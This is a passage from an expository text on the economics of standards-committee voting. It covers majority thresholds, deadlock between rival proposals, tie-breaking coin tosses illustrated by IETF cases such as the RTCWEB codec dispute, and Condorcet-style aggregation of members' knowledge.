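| 2/3 | 2.35 | 2.68 | 6.2 | 2.13 |
| 3/4 | 2.46 | 2.73 | 7.4 | 2.07 |
| Unanimity | 2.69 | 2.85 | 13.0 | 1.78 |

Here a larger required majority improves the adopted text but takes the committee longer, and the delay grows quickly near unanimity. Going from a half to three-quarters raises quality by 8% and lowers net value by 5%. Going from three-quarters to unanimity raises quality by only another 4% and lowers net value by a further 14%.

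If each draft took three months, the average wait would be 13 months with a simple majority, 22 months with three-quarters and 39 months with unanimity. But a 5% loss per quarter means a standard loses nearly a fifth of its value for each year of delay. That rate may be reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but seems too high for plumbing fittings. A smaller loss per draft would make all the waits longer, because members would lose less by holding out for a better draft.

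A simple majority (α = 1/2) does best here because it sets the committee's cut-off at δV, the lowest value that a single person who cared only about common quality would accept. With a threshold below a half, members accept drafts that are too poor, because they fear that a draft they like even less will pass without their support.

The best threshold is a half in the example only because positive and negative tastes are equally common. Compte and Jehiel find that, in general, the best threshold for a large committee of patient members equals the share of members whose taste for a typical draft is positive. If each draft slightly benefits 70% of the members and greatly harms the other 30%, with a different 30% each time, the best threshold is 70%. A supermajority can therefore be right for standards that burden a few firms and benefit many.

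In a large committee, unanimity yields less net value than a smaller required majority even when members are very patient. As δ approaches 1, adopted quality approaches the maximum of 3 under every threshold from a half upwards, but net value approaches 3 − (2α − 1), which is 3 for a simple majority, 2.5 for three-quarters and 2 for unanimity. Patient members lose less by waiting, but they use up that benefit by holding out for drafts that suit them better.

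The model probably exaggerates these delays. After a failed vote, a real editor reads the objections and changes the clauses that caused them, so the next draft should have a better chance of passing than a random one. But including an editor who adjusts the text to win votes also brings back the possibility of dilution.

### Small and patient committees

The case against unanimity also depends on the committee being large. Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007), in *Search by Committee*, study a similar search by a committee of fixed size whose members' valuations of each option are independent. They prove that the best voting threshold never falls as members become more patient, and that unanimity is best once they are patient enough.

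They explain that members can harm each other in two ways. Some can stop the search when another member dislikes the current option, or prolong it when another member likes that option. A higher threshold makes the first harm rarer and the second more common. When members lose almost nothing by waiting, a prolonged search does them little harm, but a bad result still harms them.

In a committee of three, members must be very patient for unanimity to serve them better than a two-thirds rule. Suppose each member's valuation of a draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, each member's expected value is 0.61 under a two-thirds rule and 0.54 under unanimity. At 0.99, both rules give about 0.67. At 0.999, unanimity gives 0.80 and the two-thirds rule gives 0.70.

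Compte and Jehiel reconcile the two results by pointing to the order in which the limits are taken. Unanimity is best for any fixed committee if its members are patient enough, but for any fixed degree of patience, a large enough committee does better with a smaller majority. Unanimity might therefore suit three experts settling a definition with no deadline, but it is much less promising for a ballot of 30 countries.

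### Why the two models disagree

*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) separates a voting rule's effect on whether a given proposal passes from its effect on which proposal the members vote on. Compte and Jehiel's model has only the first effect. The drafts are the same under every rule, so a higher threshold just means that fewer of them pass. In the nine-member example, the drafter knows how everyone will vote and never loses a ballot, so a higher threshold matters only because it changes what the drafter writes.

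The models also describe different disagreements. When members disagree along a single scale of stringency, a change that some consider an improvement is an excessive burden to others. A committee arguing over how many decibels a smoke alarm should produce is closer to this case. In the search model, everyone values x, and the extra quality that a large majority demands is good for the average member. That is closer to the situation of a committee choosing among several complete specifications, written elsewhere and offered without changes.

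Even in a search, the effect of the required majority depends on how many things are in dispute. *Bargaining and Majority Rules* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) shows that when drafts differ along only one dimension, members accept only a narrow range, and at most two members determine the result whatever the majority rule. When drafts differ in many ways, all members influence the result, and the range of acceptable drafts is wide except under unanimity. Changing the threshold should therefore affect the range of results less in a dispute over one number than in a dispute over a whole document.

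### When members can share the gains

Some bargaining models support a unanimity rule. In Eraslan and Merlo's *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, members divide a sum of money whose size changes from round to round. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others accept or reject it. The members' total payoff is never lower under unanimity than under any smaller majority.

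In one of their examples, three members divide a sum that is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in each round, and they discount by a factor of 0.99 per round. Under unanimity they wait for 2, and each expects about 0.65. Under majority rule they may also wait, but in another equilibrium they settle at once whatever the sum, and each expects only 0.495. Under majority rule the proposer needs only one other vote, so a member who is offered a share of the small sum accepts it because the next proposer might leave that member out. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so everyone gains from waiting for the larger sum.

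Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this in a laboratory. Groups of three divided $24, or delayed in the hope of a larger budget, with a 20% risk after each round that the game would end. When later budgets were equally likely to be $24 or $48, groups delayed when the budget was $24 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% under majority rule. When the larger budget was $96, the figures were 95% and 73%, and delay was the efficient choice in both cases.

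Much of the difference came from how members voted. In the $48 version, they rejected 58% of the proposals to divide a small budget under unanimity and only 7% under majority rule. A single vote decided almost half of the rejections under unanimity. The theory was less accurate on the exact figures, since it predicted no delay under majority rule in the $48 version. Agranov and colleagues also note that earlier experiments with a fixed budget found that unanimity can cause more wasteful delay. The advantage of unanimity in their experiment depended on the chance that waiting would bring a larger budget.

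These bargaining models fit standards committees less well than the search model does, because they assume a proposer can win votes with money, which is easy to divide and keeps its value when it changes hands. A standards committee usually has to offer a change in the text instead, which can make the standard less valuable to everyone else. The case for a high threshold is stronger where firms can compensate each other outside the text, for example through cheaper patent licences.

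### One threshold for opposed groups

The analysis so far has assumed that members' tastes vary independently, but members of a standards committee often belong to groups with a common interest. Compte and Jehiel (2011) study this case in *Group decision making*, a preliminary paper. They find that when groups have opposed interests, often no single majority threshold works well.

Suppose producers, users and regulators each have a third of the votes, and half of each group has a positive taste for a typical draft. A draft that gives every group just what it expects from waiting will then win about half the votes, so any threshold above a half causes delay. But with any threshold below two-thirds, two united groups can pass a draft that badly hurts the third, so thresholds between a half and two-thirds have both faults.

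Requiring separate approval from each group can solve the problem. If a draft needs slightly less than half of the votes within every group, patient members can get close to an efficient result. The IEEE and ANSI balance rules instead limit each group's share of the seats and still count all the votes together. The remedy also requires someone to set the thresholds for all the groups. If each group sets its own, it is tempted to demand a larger internal majority to get a better deal, and the delays return.

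### When nobody can force members to comply

In all of these models, a decision takes effect once the vote passes, but a voluntary standard may pass and then go unused. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, show that unanimity can be the best available rule when members are free to ignore the result.

In their basic model, a decision works only if every member carries it out. Suppose nine countries vote on a common standard that is worth 1 to each if all adopt it. Adoption costs 0.4 for a country that supports the standard and 1.9 for one that opposes it. Supporters therefore gain 0.6 and opponents lose 0.9. With Y supporters, adoption is worthwhile overall if 0.6Y ≥ 0.9(9 − Y), which means Y ≥ 5.4. If a court could enforce the result, the best rule would require six votes.

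Without a court, a country that loses the vote saves 0.9 by refusing to adopt. In the model, any refusal ends cooperation for good, so the country has to weigh the saving against the value of future standards. If each country is equally likely to support or oppose each future standard, the six-vote rule is worth on average 0.044 per country per decision. With a discount factor δ from one decision to the next, an outvoted country complies only if

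0.9 ≤ 0.044 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.953. If countries are less patient than that, the six-vote rule collapses and unanimity is the best they can do. It is worth only 0.0012 per decision, because nine countries seldom all agree, but no country ever has a reason to go back on its vote.

Requiring seven votes instead of six would make compliance harder. An outvoted country would still save 0.9 by refusing, but fewer standards would pass, so future cooperation would be worth less and δ would have to reach 0.970. Maggi and Morelli prove more generally that the best rule without enforcement is either unanimity or the rule that would be best with enforcement.

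Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain among members with similar interests and in organisations that make decisions often. When some issues matter much more than others, moderately patient members may do best with unanimity on the sensitive issues and majority rule on the technical ones. They say that ISO switched from unanimity to majority rule in the 1970s, and they find it hard to think of an organisation that switched from majority rule to unanimity. In their model, organisations move to majority rule because they become more valuable as they get the chance to admit more members, so an outvoted member has more to lose by defecting.

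For most standards, though, adoption need not be universal. Maggi and Morelli also consider decisions that work when only some members take part, and whose benefits go to those members. Without enforcement, the best result in one such vote is that the supporters go ahead alone once there are enough of them. A fire test for curtains can work this way, since a country that dislikes it can keep its own test. The argument for unanimity is strongest for standards like the ATM cell, which one large network can spoil for the others by refusing to adopt it. It is weak for European standards, because CEN and CENELEC members have to adopt them even if they voted against them.

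### Voting in circles

A higher threshold can also stop a committee from endlessly replacing one draft with another. Suppose three equally large groups rank drafts A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the members then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Whichever draft the committee chooses, a two-thirds majority wants to replace it.

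With four groups and four drafts arranged in the same way, three-quarters of the members always want a change, and with ten groups and ten drafts, nine-tenths do. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that without restrictions on preferences, only a 100% requirement rules out such cycles. But they show that a 64% majority suffices if voters' attitudes are similar enough.

Caplin and Nalebuff's result relies on two assumptions. First, each voter has an ideal position in a space of one or more dimensions, such as stringency and scope, and prefers proposals that are closer to it. Second, the voters' ideal positions form a single, fairly smooth cluster, without separate camps, which mathematically means that their density has to be concave. Under these assumptions, no alternative can win the 64% majority needed to replace the mean voter's ideal position. Their later paper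 proves this under weaker conditions.

The 64% figure is a rounded upper limit. For d dimensions, the exact bound is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. This is 50% with one dimension, which agrees with Black's result for a simple majority. It rises to 56% with two dimensions and 58% with three, and approaches 63.2% as the number of dimensions grows. A committee whose members differ on dozens of clauses therefore needs only a slightly larger required majority than one whose members differ on five.

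The two-thirds and three-quarters thresholds that standards bodies use are both above 64%, but this does not rule out cycles in their committees. The theorem applies to a large population spread over a continuous range. If a committee has three members and their ideal positions form a triangle, every draft loses to some other draft by two votes to one, which is a 67% majority. A committee split between two rival technologies also violates the second assumption, because its members form two clusters with few people in between.

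## Deadlock between rival proposals, and ways to end it

When a committee splits into two camps backing different technologies, compromise may be impossible, because half of one radio protocol can't be combined with half of another to make a working radio. An IEEE committee on ultra-wideband wireless networking spent three years divided between two designs, each backed by a consortium, and then disbanded. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) mention the case in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, which analyzes committees whose members can neither compromise nor pay each other to give way. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they could raise antitrust problems and partly because firms might submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

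Deadlock between rival proposals is a war of attrition, in which each camp holds out until one gives in. Holding out delays the standard and hurts both camps, but it can also reveal which proposal is better, so ending the contest early is not always an improvement.

### Committees and markets

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner first modelled a standards committee as two firms that each prefer their own technology but would rather share a standard than sell incompatible products. In a market, either firm can commit to its own design without asking the other. If one commits first, the other follows and they quickly have a standard, but if both commit at about the same time, their products are incompatible. In a committee, neither commits until the other agrees. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise the result in *Four Paths to Compatibility*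 (2011), the committee achieves coordination more often, but the market picks a winner faster.

In the 1988 model, everyone knows what each technology is worth, so the committee learns nothing by waiting. Suppose the agreed standard is worth W to the firm whose design wins and L to the other, with W greater than L. If the two firms are in the same position and behave alike, each concedes at a random time, possibly immediately. Every time a firm might choose must have the same expected value, and conceding immediately yields L, so the whole contest is worth only L to each firm. A coin toss at the start would be worth (W + L)/2 to each. If W is 2 and L is 1, each firm expects 1.5 from the coin toss and 1 from the committee, because the delay uses up everything the winner gains by winning.

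### How the contest selects the better proposal

Farrell and Simcoe's model makes waiting informative. Each side has a proposal of quality q, which only that side knows. The two qualities are independent draws from the same distribution, and either proposal is better than no standard. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor gets Wq and the other side gets Lq. The measure of vested interest is

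v = (W − L)/L.

At v = 0, everyone cares only about how good the winning proposal is, not whose it is. At v = 1, a sponsor gets twice as much from winning as from losing to an equally good rival proposal, and at v = 2, three times as much.

A side that wins gets W times the quality of its own proposal, and a side that concedes gets L times the quality of its rival's. The sponsor of a better proposal therefore has more to gain from holding out and waits longer, so the weaker proposal always drops out first. This assumes both sides use the same strategy. The model can also have an equilibrium in which one side never concedes and the other gives up at once, regardless of the proposals' quality. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had that advantage in computing.

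To see how long the contest lasts, consider a sponsor of quality q who is about to concede. Conceding now brings L × G(q), where G(q) is the average quality of the rivals who would still be holding out. With a discount rate of r per year, postponing this costs rLG(q) per year. The benefit of waiting is that the rival might concede first. A rival who concedes at that moment also has quality q, so the sponsor would get Wq instead of Lq. The sponsor is just willing to concede when

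rLG(q) = (rate at which the rival concedes) × (W − L)q.

Dividing both sides by (W − L)q gives a concession rate of rG(q)/(vq). If rivals conceded any faster, each would gain by holding out a little longer. Doubling the vested interest halves the concession rate and so doubles the delay.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then G(q) = (1 + q)/2, and a sponsor of quality q concedes at time

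t(q) = −(v/r) ln(1 − q²).

By the time the sponsor of the weaker proposal, of quality q, gives up, discounting has reduced the value of any agreement to (1 − q²)^v of what it was at the start. With v = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a contest between proposals of quality 0.5 and 0.8 lasts 2.9 years. The contest performs worst when both proposals are good. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.9, it lasts about ten years and produces a standard of quality 0.9, while a coin toss would have produced an average quality of 0.85 at once.

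### When to toss a coin

The value of the whole contest depends on the weaker of the two qualities. If the weaker quality is q, the winner has an average quality of (1 + q)/2 and the delay factor is (1 − q²)^v. The weaker of two random qualities has density 2(1 − q). Multiplying these three terms gives (1 − q²)^(v + 1), so the expected discounted quality is

∫₀¹ (1 − q²)^(v + 1) dq.

This is 8/15 (0.533) for v = 1 and 16/35 (0.457) for v = 2. An immediate coin toss gives 0.5 in both cases, so the contest is better than the coin at v = 1 and worse at v = 2. They are equal at v of about 1.4. A committee that could identify the better proposal immediately would get 0.667.

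A neutral party can do better than either by letting the contest run for a while and then tossing a coin. Suppose all types below q have already conceded. Each side concedes at the rate rG(q)/(vq), and a concession raises the expected quality by (G(q) − q)/2 compared with a coin toss, which would have picked the weaker proposal half the time. With two sides, the benefit of waiting is rG(q) × (G(q) − q)/(vq) per year, and the cost is rG(q). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

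G(q) > (1 + v)q.

If quality is uniformly distributed, this means q < 1/(1 + 2v). The neutral party should toss the coin once every type below that threshold has conceded. The threshold is 1/3 for v = 1 and 1/5 for v = 2.

For v = 1, contests that end before the toss contribute 0.309 to the expected value, found by taking the integral above only as far as 1/3. Both proposals are better than 1/3 with probability 4/9. In that case the delay factor is 8/9 and the average quality is 2/3, so these contests add 4/9 × 8/9 × 2/3 ≈ 0.263, for a total of 0.573. For v = 2, the two parts are 0.192 and 0.354, for a total of 0.546.

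The table adds a case with less vested interest. The times assume a 10% discount rate.

| Vested interest v | Coin toss at once | Contest to the end | Contest, then coin toss | Average length of full contest | Time of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.573 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.546 | 4.5 years | 0.8 years |

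The mixed rule is only 2% better than the full contest when the vested interest, v, is 0.5, but 19% better when v is 2. The neutral party should also act sooner when v is higher, because concessions then come more slowly. When v is 2, the toss decides 64% of disputes, and the better proposal wins 68% of all disputes.

These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If a few proposals are vastly better than the rest, it can be best never to intervene, because the contest keeps eliminating much weaker rivals. The model may also overstate how much waiting reveals. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may select the large firm's proposal instead of the better one. If the qualities of the two proposals always rise and fall together, the contest produces delay without revealing anything.

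### How the sides respond to a deadline

If the coin toss is held at the best moment, sponsors of poor proposals still concede before it, even if they know it is coming and could hold out for an even chance of winning. With v = 1, a sponsor whose proposal has quality 1/3 would get 2L × 1/3 from winning. Conceding to a rival whose proposal has quality somewhere between 1/3 and 1 would bring the same amount on average, L × 2/3. Sponsors of weaker proposals would gain more from losing to such a rival than from winning, so they concede without waiting for the toss.

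Other dates work less well. If the sides expect the toss earlier, some sponsors wait until the deadline to concede. The neutral party learns from these late concessions that the remaining proposals are better than it thought, and is tempted to let the contest continue. If the sides expect the toss later, sponsors stop conceding some time before it, and the extra wait is a pure loss.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest that the neutral party that breaks the deadlock could be a government agency that will choose a standard itself unless the industry agrees in time, a committee member with no stake in either proposal whose vote decides the ballot, or a customer large enough to make the market follow its choice. On a committee with several proposals, a sponsor who has already conceded could also break the tie. But a rule that any two votes settle the matter would be easy to abuse, because a coalition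 of firms often backs each proposal.

A deadline that cancels a project, rather than leading to a decision, pushes rival camps to agree only if members believe the subject will stay closed. ISO and IEC cancel projects that overrun their time limit, but if both camps still prefer either standard to none, they can propose the project again. Farrell and Simcoe note that the new contest would begin with whatever the sides learned from the old one.

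### Shortening the contest

A committee can also shorten the delay by reducing vested interest. One way is to start early, before firms have built products around their own designs, although the committee then knows less about which design is good. Another is to limit the royalties that a winner can charge, which lowers W and probably raises L. Consistent with this explanation, Timothy Simcoe's study of the IETF found slower decisions where signs of vested interest were stronger.

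Meeting more often should help much less. In the model, the two sides negotiate continuously and still take years, because a side learns about its rival's proposal only by seeing how long the rival is willing to wait. The discount rate doesn't affect the value of the contest. If each year of delay does half as much harm, the sides wait twice as long and lose the same amount in total. In 1994, the IEC reported that it had cut the time for approving and publishing standards by 60%, while the time for preparing and developing them had stayed about the same. The model predicts this, though difficult engineering could also explain it.

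More proposals make the contest longer. With three, the committee must wait for the second-best sponsor to concede. In the uniform example with v = 1, the third proposal raises the average delay from 2.3 years to 4.4.

In this model, stopping the contest early gives sponsors more reason to improve their proposals, because they benefit from an improvement only if they win, and a long contest reduces the value of winning. With uniform quality and v = 1, a small improvement in quality is worth on average 0.42W per unit to a sponsor under the full contest, 0.47W under the mixed rule and 0.5W with an immediate coin toss. Improving a proposal that is going to lose is harmful, since its sponsor then takes longer to concede. However, Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal rule of random choice could attract poor proposals from firms that would not otherwise have entered.

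### When members choose what to develop

*The Politics of Compromise* (Bonatti and Rantakari, 2013) starts before the proposals exist. Two members each choose a project to develop, anywhere on a scale from their own favourite to the other's. The harder they work, the sooner they are likely to finish. Members cannot combine finished projects, so they have to make any compromise at the design stage.

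Suppose a project at position x, between 0 and 1, is worth 1 − (1 − x)² to one member and 1 − x² to the other. Either extreme is then worth 1 to its supporter and nothing to the opponent. The midpoint is worth 0.75 to each, or 1.5 in total. But a member who develops the midpoint cares less about winning, and therefore works less hard. A committee has to balance the value of compromise against the time it takes to get a finished proposal.

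A unanimity rule can achieve the best available balance. When one member finishes a project, the other can either accept it or block it and keep developing a rival. If both finish, they fight a war of attrition, this time knowing what each project is worth. The threat of a counterproposal gives each member a reason to develop a project the other will accept immediately.

This result depends on what the members expect from the final contest. If they expect a long fight with slow concessions, they will accept whichever project comes first, and each can safely work on its own favourite. If each expects to do well once it has a counterproposal, it will block more readily, which may push both towards too much compromise. Unanimity therefore allows an efficient outcome but does not guarantee it.

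### Why an impartial decider can make proposals more extreme

In this model, a mediator who cares about both members equally leads them to develop their own favourites rather than a compromise. The mediator can choose only among finished projects, and cannot credibly promise to turn down a one-sided project when nothing better is ready. If both members were working on the midpoint, either could move its project slightly towards its favourite, and the mediator would still adopt it rather than wait. The same incentive remains after each move, so both members end up at the extremes. A mediator who may choose only once two projects are finished does somewhat better, but the members still compromise too little.

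Bonatti and Rantakari's solution in the 2013 draft is a deadline for counterproposals. When one member's project is ready, the other may accept or reject it. A member who rejects it has a fixed time to finish an alternative, which the committee must then adopt. If the time runs out, the committee abandons both projects. The first member therefore offers a reasonable project to avoid a one-sided counterproposal, and the second accepts it to avoid ending up with nothing. With the right time limit, the members develop efficient projects and neither rejects the other's.

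The published version, Bonatti and Rantakari (2016), focuses on how a committee should choose when several projects are complete. If the committee picks the best one available, members develop projects that are too polarised. A rule that favours later proposals improves the result, and it should favour them more strongly when effort is more costly or members are more impatient.

The draft and the article both warn against a referee who simply picks the best finished proposal. The deadline in the draft is an extreme kind of favouritism, because a counterproposal that arrives in time always wins. Favouring later proposals is probably easier for a standards body to adopt, since nobody has to throw away a usable specification. However, the committee must sometimes choose the worse of two finished proposals, which engineers may find hard to defend.

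### What separates the two models

Farrell and Simcoe recommend a neutral tie-breaker for some disputes, while Bonatti and Rantakari find that an impartial decider removes the reason to compromise. Their models differ mainly in whether members can still choose what to propose. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the proposals already exist but their quality is hidden, and a tie-breaker limits the time the committee spends finding out which is better. In Bonatti and Rantakari's model, members know what a finished project is worth to everyone but have yet to decide what to develop. The prospect of a long dispute can then help, because it makes them develop something the other side can accept.

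The two models also differ in what makes a proposal better. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a higher q benefits both sides, as a test method with fewer false results would. In the other model, moving a project along the scale helps one member and hurts the other, and projects near the middle are best only because the losses there are smaller than the gains.

A tie-breaker therefore seems safest when each camp has a complete specification and has stopped revising it. It is riskier at the start of a project, when the camps are still writing and each may decide to rely entirely on the tie-breaker choosing its proposal. Neither model covers a committee that can combine the best parts of both proposals in a new text, which its members often hope to do.

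### The IETF's alternatives to consensus

The IETF has written procedures for ending this kind of deadlock. Hardie (2004), in *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF*, also known as RFC 3929, sets out four options for a working group that agrees it must make a decision but cannot agree on what to decide:

- An external review team of five people reads the proposals and ranks them. Nobody who has written to the group's mailing list in the past year may serve.
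- A mixed review team does the same with six outsiders and one representative of each proposal.
- A participant drawn at random from qualified volunteers makes the decision alone.
- The organisation that assigns internet identifiers picks an option at random. This is meant for choices without technical content, such as a naming prefix, and extends to whole specifications only in "extraordinary circumstances".

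Either review team has one month, which can be extended by two weeks. Before using any of these methods, the group must have complete drafts of the proposals and must have discussed them until nobody has new technical points. This requirement resembles Farrell and Simcoe's mixed rule, since it gives the sides time to concede before anyone intervenes. It also reduces the danger that Bonatti and Rantakari describe, because the proposals are largely complete by then. Members who expect a referee from the start may still write more extreme drafts. Choosing a volunteer at random is like a coin toss weighted by how many supporters of each proposal volunteer.

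Alternative decision procedures have a weakness, because the group needs rough consensus to use one. Hardie acknowledges the objection that a group that cannot agree on a technical question may be equally unable to agree on a procedure. Farrell and Simcoe's model explains why. Before the sides know how good their proposals are, both would often accept a rule that settles the contest by coin toss. Once they know, the side with a strong proposal prefers to keep going because it expects to win.

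### The video codec dispute

The best-documented attempt to use these procedures was by RTCWEB, the IETF group working on video calls in web browsers. Its members agreed that every product should support the same codec (the method for compressing video) so that any two could connect. One camp wanted H.264, which had wide hardware support but required royalties for some uses. The other wanted VP8, on which nobody was collecting royalties.

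In *Video Codec Selection*, a presentation to the group, Roach (2012) rated the two codecs as about equal in quality, compression and complexity. If that was right, a war of attrition could reveal little about technical quality, while the licences and existing hardware gave many participants a strong vested interest. The theory favours a quick random choice under those conditions. Roach argued that outside reviewers would probably do no better than chance, but that the codecs differed too much for a purely random assignment. That left only one of Hardie's four methods, in which a randomly chosen volunteer makes the decision.

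The group did not take this option. In a later poll that webrtcHacks describes, people in the meeting room leaned towards H.264 and the smaller number taking part remotely favoured VP8, so there was no consensus. In November 2013 the chairs, who included Hardie, suggested a ranked vote among the participants. Westerlund (2013), writing for them in *Proposed Video Selection Process*, explained that they had first proposed an external review team but now believed the group would not consent to it. In the mailing-list thread *Alternative decision process in RTCWeb* (2013), Ted Lemon argued that someone should at least ask the group whether it would accept a coin toss.

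The deadlock ended a year later with a compromise. According to the minutes of the IETF's November 2014 meeting, the chair found rough consensus for text requiring browsers to support both codecs. The group would reconsider if one of them became royalty-free.

Requiring both codecs is better for compatibility than letting each browser maker choose one, because any two browsers that follow the standard will have a codec in common. But every browser maker then has to support two, and the requirement left adoption in doubt. An Apple representative said the company would not ship technology covered by the kind of patent declaration that Nokia had made against VP8, and a participant from Microsoft called the double requirement too great a burden. The compromise took at least two and a half years from Roach's presentation, and a coin toss in 2012 could have saved most of that time. But the losing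 camp might then have ignored the result, leaving the group with a standard but without the compatibility it wanted.

### A coin toss in practice

Another IETF group, Softwire, did toss a coin. It was choosing how to carry traffic with older IPv4 internet addresses across networks that use the newer IPv6. The main candidates were MAP-E, which wraps IPv4 packets inside IPv6 ones, MAP-T, which translates them, and 4rd-U, which combined both approaches. After a meeting in spring 2012 ended without a decision, Go6's *IETF to standardize new democratic selection mechanism* (2012), a joking post by a participant, proposed a standard for the coin, including its weight and the minimum height of the throw.

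The chair, Suresh Krishnan, soon used a real coin toss. In an exchange preserved in *The coin toss* (Dec, 2014), Krishnan explained that the group had been split over whether to treat MAP-E and MAP-T as one solution or two, and that the toss settled only this question. The group then used ordinary consensus calls to put MAP-E on the path to becoming a standard and to give MAP-T the lower status of an experimental document. Wojciech Dec, one of MAP-T's developers, replied that separating the two had in effect decided MAP-T's status as well.

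In November 2014, Ted Lemon asked the group to reconsider. Rémi Després objected that changing the decision without revisiting the technical arguments would go against IETF practice. In *map-t to proposed standard rather than experimental*, Mallette (2014) answered that the coin flip was "not exactly a technical decision" either. The IETF published *Mapping of Address and Port using Translation (MAP-T)* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2015) on its standards track in July 2015.

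The toss got the group moving again, and its result stood, since MAP-T remained a separate specification. MAP-T's experimental status did change. Although a later consensus call had set that status, Mallette could still use the coin flip as an argument for reopening the decision. Farrell and Simcoe warn that an openly random decision may make people less willing to adopt the standard. The HTTP/2 group had less trouble with its coin flip, probably because it used the coin for minor points on which few members had much at stake. A coin toss saves the most time where vested interest is high, but the losing side then also has the most reason to challenge it.

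Krishnan's toss did not follow Hardie's procedure for random choice, and the RTCWEB group rejected the procedures it considered. Other groups may have used one without attracting attention. Hardie had intended the IETF to regularly use any method that proved useful, but RFC 3929 still has the experimental status it received in 2004. A standards body that wants a workable tie-breaker would probably have to write it into a committee's rules at the start, when it is easier to agree on because members don't yet know which proposal they will defend. But members would then write their proposals with the tie-breaker in mind, and Bonatti and Rantakari expect an impartial decider to do harm in that situation.

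## Who sits on the committee and what they reveal

A standards committee brings together people who know different things. A smoke alarm manufacturer knows what a louder alarm costs, a fire investigator knows which alarms people slept through, and a test laboratory knows whether two technicians would get the same reading. But people with different knowledge often have different interests too, which affects what they tell each other.

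### Five members who are each right 70% of the time

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic case for pooling knowledge in 1785. Suppose five members vote on whether a test method is sound, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Each has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.837.

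The committee is therefore right 84% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With 15 such members, the figure is 95%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the figure approaches 100% as the committee grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time.

A unanimity rule wastes much of this knowledge if everyone votes honestly. All five members approve a sound method only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but they almost never approve a flawed one (0.3⁵, or 0.2%). If four votes are enough, they pass 53% of sound methods and 3% of flawed ones. That may be a good trade-off for a standard that lawmakers intend to make binding.

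Condorcet's calculation assumes that members vote according to their own information, get that information without effort or expense, all want the correct decision, and do not talk before voting (Gerling, Grüner and colleagues, 2003, *Information Acquisition and Decision Making in Committees*).

The calculation also treats all members as equally competent. If one member of three is right 90% of the time and the other two 55%, a majority is right only 75% of the time, and the committee would decide better if the weaker two abstained. Gerling and colleagues describe a model in which poorly informed voters abstain for this reason, even though voting takes no effort. The model supports ISO and IEC's advice that national bodies without expert input should abstain.

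### Members who share a source

Suppose two of the five members work for the same firm and rely on the same laboratory report, so they are always right or wrong together. The majority is then right 78% of the time, the same as for a committee of three independent members. If three members share the report, they decide every vote, and the committee is right only 70% of the time.

Part of this loss comes from missing information and part from the extra weight of the shared report. With three colleagues on it, the committee has three independent sources instead of five. If it gave the colleagues one vote between them, it would be right 78% of the time. Limiting an interest group's share of the seats can recover the eight points lost to the extra weight, but recovering the six lost to missing information requires two new independent sources.

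Members' employers and interest categories are also poor guides to who relies on the same source of information. A firm's acoustics engineer and its warranty manager may know different things about alarms. Five experts from five rival firms may all rely on the same published trial, even though the allocation of seats would look perfectly balanced.

### Voting as if one's vote decides

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that people can't be expected to vote honestly when a decision must be unanimous, even if they all want the right result. They write about juries, but the argument also applies to a committee that needs all five votes to approve a test method.

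A member's vote matters only if the other four vote yes. If those four are voting honestly, they all have favourable evidence. Even a member whose own evidence is unfavourable should then put the odds that the method is sound at (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, if sound and flawed methods are equally common. So the member votes yes despite having doubts. Many people on real committees will recognise the informal version, in which a doubtful expert assumes the others must have checked.

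If everyone always voted yes, however, four yes votes would no longer be reassuring. In equilibrium, members with doubts vote yes with some probability b. A member then votes yes to a sound method with probability 0.7 + 0.3b and to a flawed one with probability 0.3 + 0.7b. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a doubtful member is indifferent when

[(0.7 + 0.3b)/(0.3 + 0.7b)]⁴ = 7/3,

which gives b ≈ 0.58.

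| Rule and behaviour | Sound methods approved | Flawed methods approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five, honest | 84% | 16% |
| Four of five, honest | 53% | 3% |
| Unanimity, honest | 17% | 0.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic | 51% | 18% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity does worse than a simple majority on both counts. Making the committee larger does not help. Under unanimity, a 12-member committee approves 21% of flawed methods, and the figure levels off at about 23% as the committee grows. A simple majority avoids this problem in the example because a member's vote matters only when the other four split two to two, and the member should then vote according to their own evidence.

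### Talking before the vote

Committees usually discuss a draft before they vote on it. If the five members tell each other honestly what they have found, they can all vote for whichever conclusion most of the evidence supports. A unanimity rule then gives the right answer 84% of the time, just as a simple majority does.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that honest voting can be an equilibrium if jurors communicate or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, and that unanimity then does better than any other rule. A failed standards ballot is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, since the draft usually comes back after revision. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result is therefore less worrying for standards bodies than for the juries they modeled.

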